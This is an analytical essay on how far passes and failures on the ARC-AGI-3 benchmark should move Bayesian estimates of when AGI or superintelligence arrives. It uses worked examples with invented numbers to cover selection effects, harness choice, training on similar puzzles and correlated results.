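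Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* suggested that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 could be an early warning. A test is useful as an alarm if systems rarely pass it unless superintelligence is close. The test in the example doesn't meet that standard. Of its 75 passes, 56 happen in futures without superintelligence by the date, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false.

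### Does failure refute AGI while success proves nothing?

Sceptics often say that failing ARC-AGI shows a system isn't AGI, but passing doesn't show that it is.

We can test the claim on 100 imagined systems, ten of which are AGI. If passing is necessary for AGI, all ten pass, and any system that fails is not AGI. If passing isn't sufficient, some of the other 90 pass too, say 27 of them. A system that passes then has a 10 in 37 chance of being AGI, or 27%, up from 10% before the test.

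A pass does not make it certain that a system is AGI, but here it nearly tripled the probability. It would leave the probability unchanged only if every system that wasn't AGI was also certain to pass. In that case no system would ever fail, and the test could not rule out AGI for any of them.

"Necessary" is also a little too strong, because a capable system can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two memory settings, and the company says this wasn't the first time a generic harness had produced a misleadingly low score. OpenAI also points out that models aren't told how their play will be scored. A capable model could therefore lose points by making moves it didn't need. If one of the ten AGIs failed for such a reason, a failure would lower the probability to about 1.6% instead of zero.

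All of this concerns whether an existing system is AGI, and people are mistaken when they turn it into a claim about dates. If passing is necessary, AGI can't arrive before some system passes, so today's failure rules out AGI today. But someone who expects AGI in 2029 already believed that today's systems weren't AGI, so they learn almost nothing from the failure. Even if a pass must come first, we can't infer from that how long it will take.

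A low score is also weak evidence about the length of that wait. Alberto called Sol's 7.8% "scandalously bad and scandalously good", because it was far below what people manage but about 20 times what GPT-5.5 had scored three months earlier. Someone who looked only at the gap between Sol and people would have expected a much longer wait than the two months it took, at least with the Provider Adapter.

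### Why a failure at release is weak evidence

New benchmarks nearly always start with low scores, because their makers pick tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize says that its benchmarks must advance as frontier AI does.

If the models of March 2026 had been twice as capable, the designers would have noticed that AI could already play many of their draft games, and they would have built harder ones. ARC Prize's launch announcement might have read much the same.

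This is a selection effect. If models have a 99% chance of failing a new test at release when superintelligence is coming soon, and a 100% chance when it isn't, a failure lowers a 20% belief that it is coming soon to 19.8%. The failure does show that something ordinary people can learn was still beyond the models, but it barely helps us tell whether superintelligence is near.

The same goes for older models tested afterwards, such as the OpenAI models behind the "flat line" of zeros on ARC-AGI-2. If the newest models fail a test, weaker ones from earlier years almost certainly will too, so their zeros add hardly any evidence.

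The effort designers needed to find such tasks would be more informative. If they could once find a suitable task in an afternoon and now need months, the gap is narrowing, even if every published test starts near 0%. A count of the draft tasks they dropped because models already solved them would therefore be more useful than the launch score. In a discussion of whether benchmarks are doomed, Epoch AI was fairly relaxed about this, arguing that AI systems still can't do plenty of things and that testing those things may simply cost more.

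### The time until a pass

Once a test is released, its makers can no longer adjust it to keep models failing, so the time since its release becomes informative. To see how informative, we can divide the 75 passes in the first example by date. As before, the numbers are invented.

| What has happened | Futures with superintelligence by the date | Futures without | Chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
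| Models fail on release day | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| A model passes in the first six months | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| No model has passed after six months | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |
| A model passes in the second six months | 7 | 32 | 18% |
| No model has passed after a year | 1 | 24 | 4% |

Failure is weak evidence on release day and becomes stronger evidence with each month it continues. An early pass raises the belief from 20% to 33%, but a pass in the second half of the year lowers it to slightly below 20%, because most late passes occur in futures where progress is slow.

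Chollet had expected a model to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and after Astra's result he said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted. To estimate how far such a surprise should move a belief, suppose that the typical time to a pass is six months if superintelligence is coming by the date and twelve months if it isn't, and that in each case the actual time has about a two-thirds chance of falling within a factor of two of the typical time. If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a pass at six months is 1.65 times as likely in the first case as in the second, which raises a 20% belief in the first case to 29%.

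If forecasters could predict the time to within a factor of 1.4 just as reliably, the likelihood ratio would be 7.4 and the belief would rise to 65%. But their record doesn't justify assuming that much precision. They have missed some benchmark scores by tens of percentage points, so a model that arrives in half the expected time is only a moderate surprise.

Comparing a test's lifespan with what people predicted for it is more useful than comparing the lifespans of different tests. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test released in late 2023, lasted about two years according to Epoch AI, even though reasoning models arrived in the meantime. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months with the Provider Adapter. Part of the difference must come from the tests themselves and from how much companies cared about them. For instance, benchmarks written by experts tend to last longer than those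 written by crowd workers.

The choice of harness also matters here. A model passed ARC-AGI-3 within six months with the Provider Adapter, but no model had reached 85% after more than eight months with the Standard harness. In the example, the first result gives 33% and the second gives less than 12.5%, even though the models and games are the same. The only fair choice is the harness the person had in mind when they made their forecast. Someone who switches to whichever harness supports their view is treating any result as confirmation, as in the witch trials Spee described.

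### When developers prepared for the test

A model can pass a benchmark because it has become better at learning new things or because its developer trained it on thousands of similar puzzles. These two kinds of pass should not move a belief about timing equally.

In the first example, 19 futures with superintelligence and 56 without it contained a pass. Let's say that better general learning produced 13 of the 19 passes and 16 of the 56, and preparation produced the other 6 and 40. A pass through general learning then raises the belief from 20% to 45% (13 of 29), while a pass through preparation lowers it to 13% (6 of 46).

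We rarely know which kind we are looking at, but we may learn something about that from the result. The philosopher Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that the standard way of applying Bayes' rule handles such cases badly because it assumes that learning that something is true doesn't change our view of *how* it came to be true. He proposes a more flexible rule for cases where that view changes.

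Gemini 3 Deep Think scored well, but its reasoning contained ARC's colour code, which nobody had given it. That is a clue about its training. Suppose a clue like that leaves only a 10% chance that a pass came from general learning. The new belief is then 10% of 45% plus 90% of 13%, or about 16%, so the person should think superintelligence slightly less likely than before, even though the model passed.

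When Chollet announced o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, he described the system as "trained on the ARC-AGI-1 Public Training set" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize had published those puzzles for training, so this broke no rule, but the pass is somewhat weaker evidence than one from a model that had never seen the format. For ARC-AGI-3, no one outside the companies knows how much they practised on similar games.

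A harness built for particular games can raise the same doubt. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize lists such results on a separate community leaderboard and warns against reading them as progress towards AGI. The Provider Adapter's general memory features weaken Astra's result much less.

Preparation is still relevant to timing, though. If a company can train a model to handle any well-defined task within a few months, it may be able to automate a great deal of work, one task after another. OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't depend on how a system acquired its skills, so someone who uses it has less reason to discount a pass that came from training, provided the method also works for tasks that are harder to grade than games.

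The result itself may also be less certain than it looks. Anyone who updated on Astra's apparent 92-point jump had to go back and update on a 55-point one instead after TNW pointed out that the larger figure mixed two harnesses. The standard account of updating beliefs doesn't allow for such corrections because, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, it assumes people accept the evidence with complete certainty.

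### Several passes, one advance

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several passes only if, once we know whether superintelligence is coming by the date, one pass wouldn't help us predict the others. In that case, three passes with a ratio of 1.36 each would have a combined ratio of 1.36 × 1.36 × 1.36, or 2.5, which would raise a 20% belief to 38%.

Benchmark results are seldom like that. A better training method can raise a model's scores in games, coding and mathematics at once. If the first pass made the other two certain, they would add no evidence, and the belief would stay at 25%. Schwarz describes a similar puzzle about reasons for action, which he takes from another philosopher, Nair. In it, two equally strong reasons together are sometimes twice as strong as one, sometimes no stronger, and sometimes weaker.

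The correct method is to ask how likely the second result was given the first. In the autumn of 2026, several companies followed OpenAI on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% a day later and GPT-6.2 100% a week after that. Once Astra had shown that a language model could do it, the other leading companies were likely to catch up in both fast and slow futures. If we put the chance that they would do so within a few months at 90% in a fast future and 85% in a slow one, their success raises a 25% belief in a fast future only to about 26%.

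The later passes are more useful for judging whether Astra's score depended on some peculiarity of OpenAI's software. They make that unlikely, but they don't rule out that all three companies prepared for the games.

Failures can also share a cause. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used an official harness that didn't suit OpenAI's models, so their low scores were not independent signs of weak reasoning.

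Readers can just as easily count one result twice by counting people's reactions to it. Chollet moved his AGI forecast closer largely because of Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. Pixel Magazine argued that such a change deserves attention when it comes from the creator of the test everyone cites, which is reasonable for someone who hasn't seen the scores. A reader who has already taken Astra's score into account should give Chollet's forecast extra weight only for what he knows beyond the score, such as how hard the games were to design and what he had expected models to get wrong.

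### The case for a large update

A single pass should move people most if it contradicts a theory that was their reason for thinking AGI or superintelligence was far away. Chollet's account of intelligence was such a theory for some of his readers. The Decoder reported that he compares skill to using existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. On that view, training a model on more data gives it more roads but doesn't make it any better at building them, so no amount of scaling would enable it to pass a test that required new ones.

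For example, suppose a theory says that current methods can't learn unfamiliar tasks. If the theory is true, superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving by the date, and a model has a 2% chance of passing the test within a year. If it is false, those chances are 35% and 60%. The table shows how a pass changes the forecasts of people who started with different degrees of confidence in the theory, assuming that the pass affects their forecasts only by lowering that confidence.

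| Confidence in the theory | Chance of superintelligence before the pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.5% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 23% |

The person who was most confident in the theory has to change their estimate the most, more than tripling it, while the person who never believed the theory hardly changes theirs.

Something like this happened on an effective altruism forum after o3 passed ARC-AGI-1. One user had found Chollet's arguments convincing, mainly because he had an unbeaten benchmark to support them, and had thought there was a fairly significant chance that AGI was impossible this century. After o3, the user thought it much less plausible that AGI was still 100 years away. Another user, who already expected AGI in the 2030s, saw the result as a concrete step forward but kept the same dates because o3 still lacked proper memory and had trouble planning.

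Defenders of the theory about the limits of scaling replied that it might still be true, because o3 did a large amount of extra computation on each puzzle before answering and wasn't simply a bigger version of OpenAI's old model. The first user answered that this made little difference to how seriously to take o3, because either Chollet had been wrong about the obstacle or OpenAI had found a way around it.

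That seems right but incomplete. If each obstacle takes a new idea to overcome, the date of AGI depends on how many are left, and we can't tell that from one pass.

Marcus, who supports symbolic world models, took Astra's notes as a vindication rather than a refutation. Even if a theory is right about what AI was missing, its supporters should expect AGI sooner once a model seems to have it. How much sooner depends on how important they thought that obstacle was and on how robust Astra's ability to build such world models is, which Marcus calls "THE key question."

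Few theories come with a number like the 2% in the example, which is a more serious weakness in the case for a large update. Chollet doubted that scaling alone could produce general intelligence, but he also predicted that a frontier model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, so the pass can't have refuted what he believed in 2026. ARC Prize did make one prediction that clearly failed, when it assumed that AI would keep needing many more moves than people. But few people had based a forecast of AGI on that assumption, so its failure shouldn't change many forecasts by much.

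### The case for almost no update

By September 2026, anyone who followed AI had good reason to expect that a model would eventually pass ARC-AGI-3, so a model that could learn small grid games was not much of a surprise. Models had already passed both earlier versions, and other evidence suggested they could handle unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's July post says that Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. It also cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a video game released after the model's training data ended.

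The games are also very different from most of what people mean by AGI. One forum user argued that it was hard to draw conclusions about timing from ARC-AGI unless you were very confident that abstract shape puzzles matter for concrete work. If superintelligence depends mainly on automating research, a pass on ARC-AGI-3 might be almost equally likely whether superintelligence is two or twenty years away.

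This is a good argument against reading much into the fact that a model passed. It is less convincing about the date, because it applies only to people who expected a pass by then. Someone who thought a pass was certain within three years, but equally likely at any time in that period, gave it only a 15% chance of happening as early as it did, so the date should still have surprised them.

People who make this argument also have to apply it to failures. If the games are too narrow for a pass to matter, the scores below 1% in March didn't matter much either. Giving more weight to failure than success, as in the first example, can be consistent only for someone who had expected a pass, not for someone who thought current methods would never get there.

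Many small updates can add up to a large one. Ten results with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would raise a 20% belief to 39%, although none would move it by more than about two and a half percentage points on its own. This calculation assumes that the results are independent, which ten record scores from models released in the same autumn are not.
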